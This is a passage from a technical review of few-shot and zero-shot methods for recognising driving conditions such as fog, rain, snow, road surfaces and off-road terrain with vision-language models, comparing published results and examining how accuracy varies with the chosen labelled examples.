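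L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The engineer can use this loss to train every weight, or use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a frozen matrix. A 768 by 768 frozen matrix has 589,824 values. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they have only 6,144 values to train, about 1% as many.

A few examples can be enough to fine-tune a vision-language model because it can already answer questions about images. Each question names a condition, and the labelled answers shift the point at which the model switches from no to yes. Most answers for a typical image are no, since few conditions are present at once. The model can then lower its loss by leaning towards "no" on every question, which makes it miss conditions that are present. Balancing the yes and no answers counters this, but engineers have few yes answers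 for rare conditions.

### Putting labelled examples in the prompt

A large multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. It allows in-context learning, in which the engineer puts the labelled examples into the prompt: a road image followed by "fog", another followed by "no fog", and finally the query image. An encoder turns each picture into a series of vectors, which the model processes in one sequence with the words. The model then computes the probability of each possible answer given everything before it:

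p(answer | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x)

Examples in the prompt don't change the model's parameters, so they have no effect once removed and don't affect other uses of the same model. The instructions and labels already define the task. The examples show where the boundary between labels lies, for instance that thin mist over a field counts as "no fog". The engineer can also add a written rule to the prompt.

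The model must process the examples again with every query, unless the software stores the intermediate results for the fixed part of the prompt. Including examples for every concept in ODD-TAX-232 would make the prompt very long, but asking about one concept at a time requires 232 queries per scene. No training step shows whether the model has learned from the examples, so the engineer has to compare its answers with and without them.

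### Which methods do best with 1 to 16 images?

Most recent comparisons use the 11 datasets on which Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp. These include datasets of flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite images, but none of road weather. The closest is SUN397, a collection of scenes.

Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026), in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, trace the failures of training all of CLIP's weights on so few images to the optimiser. For years, many researchers had assumed that such training would overfit. The usual optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. With only a handful of images, this estimate is too small, so the steps become too large. With one image per class on three datasets, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as that of plain gradient descent.

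Plain gradient descent on all the weights beat LoRA, CoOp and several other methods at every number of images from 1 to 16. When Mrabah and colleagues scaled Adam's first step down to match that of plain gradient descent, Adam's average accuracy on six datasets rose from 14.5% to 76.0%, slightly above the 74.9% of plain gradient descent. Adam also worked well with lower learning rates, which fits Luo and colleagues' explanation that small changes preserve the model's knowledge. It is less certain that full fine-tuning is better than LoRA, because Mrabah and colleagues used one fixed configuration for each method, and Luo and colleagues found that the two performed almost equally when used to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder.

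Other recent work combines the older methods. *SD-LoRA* (Mohammad, Behera and colleagues, 2026) adds a Tip-Adapter store to a CLIP model with LoRA, along with an extra network, used only during training, that relates small patches of each image to one another and to the class names. These additions raised accuracy by 1.8 to 3.0 points over LoRA alone, depending on the number of images. *Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters* (2026) describes a similar network for a frozen CLIP and reports higher accuracy than its competitors on all 11 datasets. Such gains may not carry over to weather, because attention to patches helps when classes differ in small details, such as the petals of two flowers, while fog changes the whole image.

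Methods without gradient training have also caught up with trained ones. *LE-GDA* (2026) models the embeddings of each class as a Gaussian distribution and calculates the boundaries between classes directly, using several layers of the encoder. With 16 images per class, it averaged 79.5% over four encoders, compared with 77.9% for the best trained method with a store. It would probably do less well with only one or two images per class, which give little information about the shape of a distribution.

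These results do not show which method is best, because the papers use different encoders and compare against different methods. Apart from the failures of Adam, most of the reported gains are between one and three points, much smaller than the differences between encoders in Luo and colleagues' comparison.

### The data cost has moved to pre-training

Few-shot counts include only the labelled images for the new task. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, each used 32 times, which makes 12.8 billion image viewings. Radford and colleagues calculate that these would take 405 years at one per second. The engineer saves labelling work, because the captions came with the images and many users share the trained model. But the recogniser still depends on more data than ordinary supervised training uses, and other people collected that data earlier with no particular ODD in mind.

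The training data's coverage of rare road conditions is usually unknown. Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. An engineer can't tell from this how many of the fog pictures show a road, or how many were taken from windscreen height. Caption writers also mention what interests them, so the caption for a photograph of a sports car in drizzle may leave out the drizzle, and the model may learn nothing about it.

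CLIP performs poorly even on some familiar tasks. It recognised only 88% of handwritten digits, fewer than a simple classifier on raw pixels, and a search found almost no similar images in its training data. It was also weak at recognising German traffic signs, and its estimates of the distance to the nearest car could be close to random.

A few examples cannot fill such a gap. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) finds that learned prompt vectors roughly match LoRA with ten examples, and argues that neither method can supply knowledge the pre-trained model lacks. For a new field, it recommends training prompts with up to eight learned vectors as a low-effort check. If accuracy starts very low and hardly rises, the engineer needs a specialist model or heavier training.

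Pre-training data may also contain the test images, especially when they come from a public dataset or the web, so a good score could reflect memory of those images. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's pre-training data for images from 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest estimated gain was 0.6 points. This suggests that the overlap had little effect on CLIP's scores, but they could not check how many copies their detector missed among 400 million images, and the result does not transfer to models trained on other data. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by testing on its own unpublished recordings.

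### Everyday words and measured limits

An ODD may set a limit in physical units, such as rain in millimetres per hour or visibility in metres. Meteorologists usually call it fog when visibility falls below 1,000 metres, but a car's ODD might permit driving down to 200. People caption photographs "foggy" whether visibility is 150 metres or 800, so the description "a foggy road" covers conditions both inside and outside that ODD. Writing "visibility below 200 metres" in the prompt is unlikely to solve this, since few captions contain measurements and CLIP did poorly at judging distance.

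Radford and colleagues acknowledge that many visual concepts are hard to specify in text alone. Labelled images are most useful for these concepts. To teach the 200-metre limit, the engineer needs images from just above and just below it. An annotator cannot reliably label these by eye, so each image needs a measurement taken at the same time and place. Even a small support set may therefore be expensive per image. Some quantities may not be visible in an image. For example, a single frame can show wet asphalt and drops on the lens without showing how much rain is falling per hour.

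### Tuning on some conditions can harm others

An engineer may have examples of fog and rain but none of dust, and hope that the model will go on recognising dust from its description. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, tested this situation. They tuned prompts on some of the classes in each dataset, with 16 images per class, and then measured accuracy separately on those classes and on the rest:

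| | 11 datasets: tuned classes | 11 datasets: other classes | Scenes (SUN397): tuned classes | Scenes (SUN397): other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% | 69.4% | 75.4% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% | 80.6% | 65.9% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% | 79.7% | 76.9% |

Compared with untuned CLIP, CoOp gained 13 points on the tuned classes and lost 11 on the others. CoCoOp, the paper's proposed remedy, uses a small network to adjust the prompt vectors to each image, and it recovered most of the loss. The comparison somewhat favors untuned CLIP, because its developers chose the hand-written prompts using all the classes in the test data.

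Other tuning methods can do more damage to a model's accuracy on classes it wasn't tuned on. On one dataset in *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), LoRA reached 93.5% on the tuned classes but only 35.9% on the others. SAFT, which trains a small subset of the existing weights, reached 93.7% and 70.3%. A high score on the tuned classes therefore doesn't show how much accuracy the model has lost on other classes.

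The harm is smaller when the tuning covers many kinds of image. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites results for CoOp prompts tuned on the varied classes of ImageNet. These prompts averaged 63.9% accuracy on ten other datasets, compared with 64.6% for untuned CLIP. A support set of fog and rain is much narrower than ImageNet. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) found that prompt tuning can also leave a model overconfident on classes it was not tuned on. After tuning on fog and rain, the engineer therefore has to retest dust and snow as well, even though these conditions may have the fewest test images.

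## How well do these methods recognise driving and off-road conditions?

Most of the comparisons so far used photographs of flowers, aircraft or everyday objects, and a method that can tell two flowers apart may still confuse fog with drizzle. ContextVLM tests the recognition of driving conditions more directly. Sural and colleagues asked two vision-language models 24 yes/no questions about each driving scene. They tested both models without tuning, then tested one of them after tuning it on 4 to 256 examples.

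### ContextVLM before tuning

The smaller model, ViLT, has 87 million parameters, and the larger one, LLaVA, has 13 billion. On the 1,467 hand-labelled images, ViLT was nevertheless more accurate, and it missed about half as many of the conditions that were present:

| Images | Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,467 | LLaVA | 90.7% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| All 1,467 | ViLT | 93.0% | 83.6% | 91.3% |
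| KITTI (500) | ViLT | 96.7% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| nuScenes (300) | ViLT | 92.4% | 80.2% | 92.6% |
| Pittsburgh (321) | ViLT | 91.1% | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| Web (346) | ViLT | 90.1% | 76.1% | 90.5% |

ViLT did best on KITTI's mostly fair-weather daytime scenes and worst on the web images, where about one in four of its reports was a false alarm. Sural and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the web images' lower resolution and greater variety, but these images also contain more of the rarer conditions, such as snow and tunnels.

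ViLT's accuracy of 93% is less impressive given that a model that always answered "no" would reach about 74%. This baseline can be worked out from the recall (0.913) and precision (0.836) in the table. If a share π of the correct answers is "yes", missed conditions make up (1 − 0.913)π of all answers, and false alarms make up 0.913π × (1/0.836 − 1). Together these come to about 0.27π, which must equal the error rate of 7.0%, so π is about 26%. Out of 35,208 answers, ViLT missed a condition about 800 times and raised a false alarm about 1,650 times, or 1.7 wrong answers per image.

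The same problem affects the scores for single conditions. Sural and colleagues report accuracy above 98% for tunnels and bridges, and present this as evidence that ViLT copes with rare conditions. But they give only accuracy for each condition, so readers cannot tell how many of the tunnels the model found. Accuracy was lower for lane markings, partly because the model mistook pedestrian crossings and other paint on the road for lane lines.

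ViLT is fast enough to use in a car. On a small graphics card in the test vehicle, it took 10.5 milliseconds per question, or about a quarter of a second for all 24. A car at 100 km/h travels seven metres in that time. LLaVA took 27 seconds on a laptop graphics card, even with all the questions combined into one, and the car would travel about 760 metres in that time.

### Tuning on 4 to 256 examples

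Sural and colleagues then fine-tuned ViLT on 4, 16, 64 or 256 examples, separately for the hand-labelled set and the 66,647 images labelled by other models. They tested on a held-out 30% of each set. With 256 examples, F1 rose by around 10% and accuracy by more than 5% on both sets. Most of the improvement came with the first 64 examples. However, recall tended to fall with the fewest examples and recovered only with 64 or more.

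Sural and colleagues explain the drop by saying that a model with little data to learn from becomes more cautious about answering "yes". A shortage of "yes" answers encourages this tendency. The training settings may have added to it. They processed up to 256 question-answer pairs per update and went through the data ten times, so with four examples the model received only ten updates. That may be enough to change how readily it answers "yes", but probably too few for it to learn much about what fog looks like.

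Accuracy and F1 can both improve while the recogniser becomes less safe. Suppose that 260 of 1,000 correct answers are "yes", and compare ViLT's error rates before tuning with those of an invented tuned model:

| | Missed conditions | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 23 | 47 | 93% | 87% | 91% |
| After tuning (invented) | 39 | 11 | 95% | 90% | 85% |

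The tuned model makes fewer errors in total but misses 16 more conditions than the untuned model. If missing a condition is more dangerous than a false alarm, an engineer with only four labelled examples may do better not to tune, or to lower the threshold for "yes" after tuning.

The paper is inconsistent about how many examples are necessary. Its results section reports an F1 gain of around 10% with 256 examples, but its conclusion reports a gain of over 10% with 64. The plotted curves have no printed values, so they don't resolve the discrepancy. The paper also doesn't say whether an example is an image with all its answers or a single question, so 64 examples could contain 1,536 labels or 64. The reported gain therefore came from tuning on somewhere between 64 and about 6,000 labels, far fewer than the 1.6 million answers in the machine-labelled set.

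### What the 95% accuracy covers

The paper reports over 95% accuracy on unseen data after few-shot training. About 98% of the images in the full collection have machine-made labels, so label quality matters a great deal. Sural and colleagues kept only labels on which their labelling models confidently agreed, and such models agree most readily on clear cases, such as bright sunshine or thick fog. The models would disagree on cases like thin mist at the edge of an ODD, so the test probably contains too few of them.

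It is also unclear what happened to the labels that failed this check. The paper counts 1.63 million annotations, or 24 for every image with none missing. Either that total includes answers that Sural and colleagues left out, or they recorded answers without agreement as "no". If they recorded them as "no", a slightly foggy image might be labelled "not foggy", and a recogniser that correctly reported the fog would be marked wrong.

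The division into training and test images is another concern, because the paper gives the ratio of 70 to 30 but does not say that it kept whole drives apart. The machine-labelled images all came from one car's camera, on drives in and around Pittsburgh and State College in Pennsylvania and on the 215 km route between them. Two frames taken a second apart are almost the same picture, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test partly measures memorisation. Few-shot training reduces this problem, since only a few of the test frames can have a near-copy among 256 examples, but the examples would still share their roads, camera and weather with the test images.

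A much larger study shows how far scores can drop on images from elsewhere. In *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026), Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues trained weather classifiers on 250,000 labelled images from 227 videos, each of which contributed to both the training and the test set. One of their best models recognised the type of weather with an F1 of 99.4% on that test set, but scored 81%, 90% and 98% on three outside collections.

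Shared videos are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Image2Weather, the collection with the lowest score, takes its labels from a weather website, based on each photograph's time and place. Introvigne, Ramazzina and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Environment Condition Classification for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that this source is inadequate because the weather can change quickly. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. Still, a score from shared videos is a poor predictor of performance on a new road.

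### Dusk, rain and snow in other recordings

Sural and colleagues also tested ContextVLM with ViLT on 4,000 frames from two public collections of driving videos, Boreas and the Adverse Weather Dataset. These recordings were not part of their own dataset, so they are better evidence of how the system would work elsewhere. The table gives the share of correct answers to five questions, with 1,000 frames in each column:

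| Question | Sunny day | Snowy day | Rainy day and dusk | Rainy or snowy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it daytime? | 100% | 99.8% | 41.3% | 100% |
| Is it night-time? | 100% | 99.8% | 62.6% | 100% |
| Is it sunny? | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Is it rainy? | 100% | 75.6% | 92.2% | 69.1% |
| Is it snowy? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.4% |

On the sunny day, the system answered every question correctly. On the rainy recordings that ran into dusk, it was right about daytime in only 41.3% of frames, although its "yes" answers had an average confidence of 0.955. The label is doubtful here because people would disagree about when dusk stops being day, so some of the errors come from not defining daytime clearly. The 24 conditions in ContextVLM include twilight, which would have been a better answer for some frames, but this test did not ask about it. A car with a daylight-only feature would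 still need a yes-or-no answer, so its manufacturer would have to set the limit in advance, for example as a level of illumination.

The errors on rain and snow are harder to excuse. On the snowy day, the system reported rain in about a quarter of the frames, with an average confidence of 0.947. It also recognised the snow in every frame, so a car that must avoid snow would have stopped anyway. However, a car allowed to drive in snow but not in rain would have raised false alarms in that quarter of the frames. At night, the system answered about three in ten of the rain questions and a quarter of the snow questions incorrectly. Darkness and precipitation together were harder than either alone, as one would expect if snow looks different in headlights.

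### 232 concepts without labelled examples

ContextVLM covers broad conditions, but an ODD can be much more detailed. Ünal and colleagues assembled the ODD-TAX-232 images, which cover 96 elements of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 kinds of sign, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", such as signs that are hard to read. The models were given instructions and a list of concepts but no labelled examples, so their results are a baseline that few-shot learning would have to improve on.

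Ünal and colleagues tried nine prompts with the model GPT-4o. Seven of them appear below, with their length in tokens (words or parts of words) apart from the image:

| Prompt | Tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of street, then choose from the concepts that suit it | 372 | 0.22 |
| Choose concepts, then recheck each choice | 2,793 | 0.36 |
| Choose from a single list of all concepts | 1,371 | 0.40 |
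| Five specialist roles, with eight retrieved descriptions | 1,512 | 0.53 |
| Five specialist roles | 2,117 | 0.59 |
| Five specialist roles that reason step by step, each using the earlier results | 25,980 | 0.68 |
| Five specialist roles that reason step by step, independently | 24,460 | 0.73 |

The specialist roles split the task into scenery, signs, markings, weather and trigger conditions, with a separate query for each. The best prompt adds written rules. For weather, the model first looks for precipitation or poor visibility, then identifies the main phenomenon and judges its intensity. It tells types of ice apart by size and shape. Someone had to write these rules, but they required no labelled images. The prompt is about 18 times as long as the plain list, and the model has to process the image five times.

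Prompts that worked in stages did worse, which Ünal and colleagues attribute to early errors carrying over into later steps. If the model mistakes a country road for a motorway, the correct concept may no longer be among the choices. Retrieval has the same weakness, because the correct description may not be among the eight selected. The results for the two prompts with step-by-step specialists also fit this explanation, since recall was lower when each specialist relied on earlier results.

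A simpler possible explanation for the low score for rechecking is that the test measures recall and ignores false alarms, because each image has only one label, for its most prominent concept. When the model rechecks its choices and withdraws some of them, recall can fall, but the score does not reflect any reduction in false alarms. Rechecking may therefore be more useful than its score of 0.36 suggests. For the same reason, the best prompt's recall of 0.73 does not show how many false alarms it produced.

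With the best prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 0.73, GPT-4o 0.72, Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and Molmo-72B 0.45. For weather, Maverick led with 0.77 and Gemini had 0.69, but with only 120 weather images, Maverick's five-point lead over GPT-4o amounts to about six images. Ten images per concept are also too few to certify that a model recognises any single concept.

To measure false alarms, Ünal and colleagues used a second dataset, Mapillary Vistas, in which annotators had marked many objects in each street scene. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.92. Gemini had a higher recall, 0.98, but a precision of 0.71, so about three in ten of its reports were false. All four models had higher recall on Mapillary Vistas than on ODD-TAX-232, which Ünal and colleagues attribute to Mapillary Vistas having fewer and more common categories, such as roads, buildings and standard signs. They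 warn that good results on such categories can make a model seem more ready for ODD recognition than it is.

They judge a recall of 0.73 too low for a model to serve alone as an on-board ODD sensor, because the system could activate in unsafe conditions that the model had missed. They consider it useful for offline work, such as checking a route in advance, where people can correct the errors. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the strongest models, so a current model could probably exceed 0.73. Changing the prompt raised one model's recall from 0.22 to 0.73, a larger difference than that between any two of the four models. A fair test of a newer model would therefore also need several prompts.

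Instructions can also control which kind of error a model makes. Yang, Xu and Yang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding*, had GPT-4o write prompts for a smaller model that judges weather and road wetness from roadside cameras. The prompts include a rule to choose "flooded" when it is unclear whether a road is fully wet or flooded. This rule trades more false alarms for fewer missed floods, much as lowering a threshold would. Writing it requires no labelled images, but testing it does. Yang and colleagues collected 243 clips for road wetness, but only five show a partially wet road in snow, so one wrong answer would change recall for that category by 20 percentage points.

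### What thousands of labels achieve

Ordinary supervised classifiers show how much a camera image reveals when labels are plentiful, which makes them a useful baseline for few-shot methods. Introvigne and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, trained a network, RECNet, on 12,997 labelled frames from drives in northern Europe. From a single camera image, it classified the time of day with 99% accuracy, fog with 93%, precipitation with 89% and road surface condition with 84%. The researchers explain that road surfaces are harder to classify because wet, partly snowy and fully snowy roads can look very similar in an ordinary colour image.

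If few-shot learning gives 80% accuracy on road surfaces, thousands more examples might add only a few points, and another sensor might help more. For fog, the same 80% would leave more to gain from extra examples. These comparisons are rough because RECNet chooses among several classes, while ContextVLM answers yes/no questions.

Introvigne and colleagues also measured the effect of better labels. Their network reached an average accuracy of 80% with the original labels and 90% after they relabelled the same images under the same scheme. A more detailed scheme that allowed fog and rain in one image raised it to 92%. Part of the gain may come from the test, because correct predictions are no longer marked as errors where the original label was wrong. But a gain of ten points is larger than most differences between few-shot methods. In a support set of five images, one wrong label is 20% of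 the data, so an engineer with little time might do well to spend it checking the labels.

Human annotators could not judge the intensity of rain and snow accurately enough from photographs, so Introvigne and colleagues used lidar instead. Raindrops and snowflakes produce isolated points in a lidar scan, while solid objects produce clusters. The researchers labelled precipitation as heavy when more than 8% of the points were isolated, a threshold taken from experiments in a weather chamber. They then trained the camera network on these labels. An engineer could label a small support set in the same way if the car collecting the examples has a lidar.

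*Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Elhenawy, Ashqar and colleagues, 2025) tests a use of CLIP that falls between this kind of training and the few-shot methods. It uses the Honda Scenes Dataset, about 80 hours of labelled driving video from around San Francisco. The system stores CLIP's embeddings of the training frames. For a new frame, it finds the five most similar stored frames and decides each attribute, such as weather or the presence of a tunnel, by majority vote. After fine-tuning, the larger of two CLIP models reached an F1 of 91.1% and the smaller reached 90.5%.

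This result is not few-shot, because the training set contains one labelled frame for every two seconds of video, or about 1,800 per hour. The voting rule would also fail with very few examples. The system reports a yes/no attribute only when at least three of the five stored neighbours show it, so with only two stored images of a tunnel, it could never report a tunnel. Tip-Adapter's weighted vote avoids this problem.

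The fine-tuning also loses CLIP's advantage of being able to use a condition's name to help recognise it. The text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, too few for a full description of 21 attributes, so Elhenawy and colleagues replaced the words with strings of code numbers. The tuned model therefore does not learn from the word "fog", and it could not use a new condition's name as a starting point for recognising that condition.

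The training and test trips in the Honda test do not overlap in location, a strength that ContextVLM may lack. But the F1 of 91.1% is an average in which common classes probably count for more than rare ones. Elhenawy and colleagues found that, before tuning, the models did much better when a feature was absent than when it was present, and such an average can hide that difference. They also removed frames in which none of the 21 attributes applied. An ordinary drive contains such frames, and any of them could trigger a false alarm, so precision on the road may be lower than in the test.

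### Off-road terrain

Off-road driving often requires recognising which ground a vehicle can cross. In *V-STRONG*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model to do this without hand-labelled images. They recorded a person driving an off-road vehicle and projected the path its wheels later took onto each camera image. The ground along this path served as examples of passable terrain because the vehicle had crossed it. The path covers only a narrow strip, so they used Segment Anything, a pre-trained model that outlines objects and surfaces, to include the surrounding patch of similar ground.

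The method resembles a prototypical network with a single prototype. A frozen encoder and a small trained network give every pixel s an embedding F(s), and the system keeps a running average z of the embeddings on the driven path. In a new image, it scores each pixel by cosine similarity:

score(s) = F(s)·z, with both scaled to length 1

Training pulls the embeddings of passable ground together and pushes them away from those of points outside the path or patch. A planning program then searches for a route through high-scoring pixels.

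Jung and colleagues trained the model on forest trails in Washington State and tested it in two places in California. To measure errors, they let the planning program choose routes from the model's scores and checked these against hand-labelled maps of obstacles. No vehicle drove the routes, so a "collision" means that a planned route crossed an obstacle on the map:

| Test area | Trained in the same area | Trained on forest trails only | Forest trails plus 10 samples from the test area |
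|---|---|---|---|
| Mojave Desert | 0.001 | 0.001 | not tested |
| Grassy hills with trees | 0.056 | 0.092 | 0.048 |

In the desert, the model had almost no collisions without adaptation. In the hills, adapting it with ten samples cut the collision rate by nearly half, from 0.092 to 0.048. The adapted model's rate was also 0.008 lower than that of a model trained fully in the hills, perhaps because it had learned from both landscapes. However, Jung and colleagues tested only one adaptation, so this small difference could depend on which ten samples they used. The larger reduction from adaptation is more convincing, but it comes from a single pair of landscapes.

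The ten samples required no annotator, so this study needed the least labelling effort of any here, but someone had to drive the vehicle through the new terrain first. The drive provides examples only of ground the vehicle can cross, so the model has to infer which ground it can't. On RELLIS-3D, a public off-road dataset, V-STRONG marked 10% of impassable ground as passable, compared with 26% and 46% for two earlier methods. Jung and colleagues did use the hand-labelled maps to choose some of the training settings.

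V-STRONG shows that a few samples can adapt a pre-trained encoder to a new landscape. A terrain recogniser would also have to adapt to new landscapes. However, V-STRONG does not classify the terrain, so it cannot by itself detect that a forestry robot has left an ODD limited to firm ground.

### Results by task and number of examples

The studies use different tasks and metrics, so comparing figures between rows of this table does not show which method is better. In the off-road row, a lower figure is better.

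| Task | Labelled examples for the task | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 driving conditions, ViLT (Sural and colleagues) | None | Accuracy; recall | 93.0%; 91.3% |
| The same conditions after tuning | 64 or 256 (the paper gives both) | F1 | About 10% higher than without tuning |
| The same conditions after tuning, headline result | Up to 256 | Accuracy | Over 95% |
| 232 ODD concepts, GPT-4o (Ünal and colleagues) | None | Recall | 22–73%, depending on the prompt |
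| Passable ground in grassy hills (Jung and colleagues) | None; 10 driven samples | Collisions per planned route | 0.092; 0.048 |
| Driving scenes, tuned CLIP (Elhenawy and colleagues) | Full training set | F1 | 91.1% |
| Fog; road surface (Introvigne and colleagues) | Thousands, from 12,997 labelled frames | Accuracy | 93%; 84% |
| Type of weather (Ouattara and colleagues) | 250,000 | F1 | 99.4% on shared videos; 81–98% on outside images |

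## How much does accuracy depend on which examples were labelled?

Jung and colleagues adapted their terrain model with only one set of ten samples, whereas papers on few-shot classification usually average accuracy over hundreds of episodes. The average is useful for comparing methods, but an engineer who labels five images and installs the recogniser in a car gets the accuracy of a single episode.

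### The worst of 500 episodes

Fu and colleagues measured accuracy on each of 500 episodes of 5-way 1-shot classification on *mini*ImageNet. They used LR-DC, a method that generates extra examples using information about other classes. Mean accuracy was 68.96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68.07% to 69.85%. Accuracy was close to 100% in the best episode and 37.33% in the worst, where 28 of 75 query images were classified correctly.

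The narrow interval does not mean that a new support set would give about 69%. It describes how precisely the 500 episodes locate the mean. If Z is half the width of the interval and n the number of episodes, the standard deviation of accuracy across episodes is

σ = Z × √n / 1.96

The interval here is ±0.89 percentage points over 500 episodes, so the standard deviation σ is about 10.2 points. Running more episodes narrows the interval but doesn't reduce how much the method's accuracy varies between episodes. For example, two other methods had published intervals of ±0.20 and ±0.79 but similar standard deviations, 10.20 and 9.87. By the formula, the narrower interval came from about 10,000 episodes and the wider one from about 600.

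If episode accuracies were normally distributed, only 0.135% of episodes, or fewer than one in 500, would score more than three standard deviations below the mean. For LR-DC, which had a published mean of 68.57% and a standard deviation of 10.28 points as measured by Fu and colleagues, that threshold is 37.7%, very close to the worst episode. The threshold matches the worst episode less well elsewhere. For a prototypical network on bird images with five examples per class, it is 67.5%, but the worst episode scored 53.3%.

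Support images cause only part of this spread, because each episode also has different classes and query images. At 69% accuracy, randomly drawing 75 query images would alone give a standard deviation of about five points. Removing this leaves about nine points for the classes and support images together. An engineer with a fixed list of conditions would therefore probably see a spread of less than ten points from the choice of support images, if the conditions were equally hard to tell apart.

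### Choosing a method by its worst episodes

Fu and colleagues argue that worst-case accuracy matters more than the mean in practice, and that it ranks methods differently. For 5-way 1-shot tasks on *mini*ImageNet, they give these figures:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst of 500 episodes | Average of the ten worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR-DC | 68.57% | 37.33% | 42.72% |
| CGCS | 67.02% | 38.70% | 44.00% |
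| PT+NCM | 65.35% | 32.00% | 38.13% |
| S2M2_R | 64.93% | 37.58% | 42.87% |
| MixtFSL | 64.31% | 30.67% | 35.07% |
| Negative-Cosine | 61.72% | 24.27% | 36.13% |

LR-DC has the highest mean accuracy but only the third-highest worst-case accuracy, while S2M2_R ranks fourth by mean and second by worst case. However, the means come from the original papers, whereas Fu and colleagues measured the worst episodes in their own runs. Their baseline has the same worst-case figures as S2M2_R and a mean of 67.86%. Using that mean for S2M2_R would put it second on both measures. The worst episodes of the top three methods also differ by only about one query image.

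A comparison between runs from the same study is more convincing. With a smaller encoder and one image per class, fine-tuning the whole encoder instead of only the classifier raised mean accuracy from 59.5% to 62.2%, but lowered accuracy in the worst episode from 30.4% to 25.6%. Average accuracy over the ten worst episodes hardly changed, at 35.1% and 35.3%. This average is a better basis for choosing a method because the result of a single worst episode is noisy.

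### Making fine-tuning more stable

To raise the worst case, Fu and colleagues combined three measures: partial fine-tuning and a penalty on embedding changes, both described earlier, and an average over several models. With the penalty, called stability regularisation, the loss is

L = L_C − 0.1 × cos(f(x), f̂(x))

L_C is the ordinary classification loss on the support set, f is the original encoder and f̂ the fine-tuned one. Each training step averages the cosine over 256 images x from the original training collection. If a few odd support images push the encoder far from its starting point, the cosine falls and the loss rises. For the third measure, they split this collection into four parts, fine-tuned one model with each part in the penalty, and averaged the four models' outputs. With their largest encoder, the measures had these effects:

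| Method | 1 image: mean | 1 image: worst | 5 images: mean | 5 images: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 67.9% | 37.6% | 84.6% | 58.7% |
| Also fine-tune the last block | 67.4% | 36.8% | 85.5% | 60.5% |
| Add stability regularisation | 69.4% | 40.5% | 85.9% | 63.2% |
| Average four models | 69.6% | 40.5% | 86.0% | 63.5% |

Together, the measures raised accuracy in the worst episode by three points with one labelled image per class and by five points with five. With one image, the standard deviation fell only from 9.89 to 9.64, so the worst case improved mainly because accuracy rose overall. Labelling five images per class instead of one raised accuracy in the worst episode by 23 points.

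The penalty needs no labels. It also helped when Fu and colleagues replaced the original collection with pictures of pets, flowers or cars, so an engineer might be able to use unlabelled road footage.

### Searching for a bad support set

Random draws are unlikely to include the worst possible support set. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) searched for it among 400 candidate support images per class, measuring accuracy on 200 query images per class. In one task, the classes were snails, red peppers, beds, plains and telephones. They started with a random image of each class, tried all 400 snail images and kept the one that gave the lowest accuracy. They then did the same for each other class in turn. Accuracy was 53.8% after they chose the snail image, 37% after the red pepper image and 2.9% after all five, compared with 20% for random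 guessing.

They repeated the search for six meta-learning methods on three benchmarks. The results for prototypical networks on *mini*ImageNet are typical:

| Images per class | Worst set found | Average of random sets | Best set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 53.4% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 70.6% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 75.9% | 87.3% |

Even with ten images per class, the worst labelled set gave lower accuracy than guessing. The harmful images shown by Agarwal and colleagues have correct labels, and most look typical of their class, so an annotator would have little reason to reject them.

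These results show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens. With 400 candidates in each of five classes, there are about ten trillion possible 1-shot support sets, and the search used the query labels to find one of the worst. Agarwal and colleagues say that such examples are not prevalent. The worst case in Fu and colleagues' 500 random episodes was much milder, which is consistent with that claim.

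The encoder often separated the classes well. In one task where the worst support set gave 2.9% accuracy, a linear classifier trained on all 400 images per class reached 94.3% with the same embeddings. A boundary based on one image per class depends entirely on where those images lie. Each embedding had 2,560 numbers, so images of the same class could differ in many directions, and an unlucky pair could tilt the boundary so that it cut through both classes.

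*Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) measured a similar effect for patterns, hues and shapes. It estimated a direction in a frozen embedding from one labelled image per value, such as one image for each hue, and compared that direction with the one estimated from all the images. The mean cosine similarity was 0.466, equivalent to an angle of about 62 degrees. One image per value still improved the results on average, so the instability of the estimated directions was not visible in the average result.

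Agarwal and colleagues also trained the encoder on the worst support sets they could find. For one method on small colour photographs, this raised the worst accuracy on the training classes from 9.7% to 93.5%, but the worst accuracy on new classes stayed at about 5%.

### Confidence intervals over reused images

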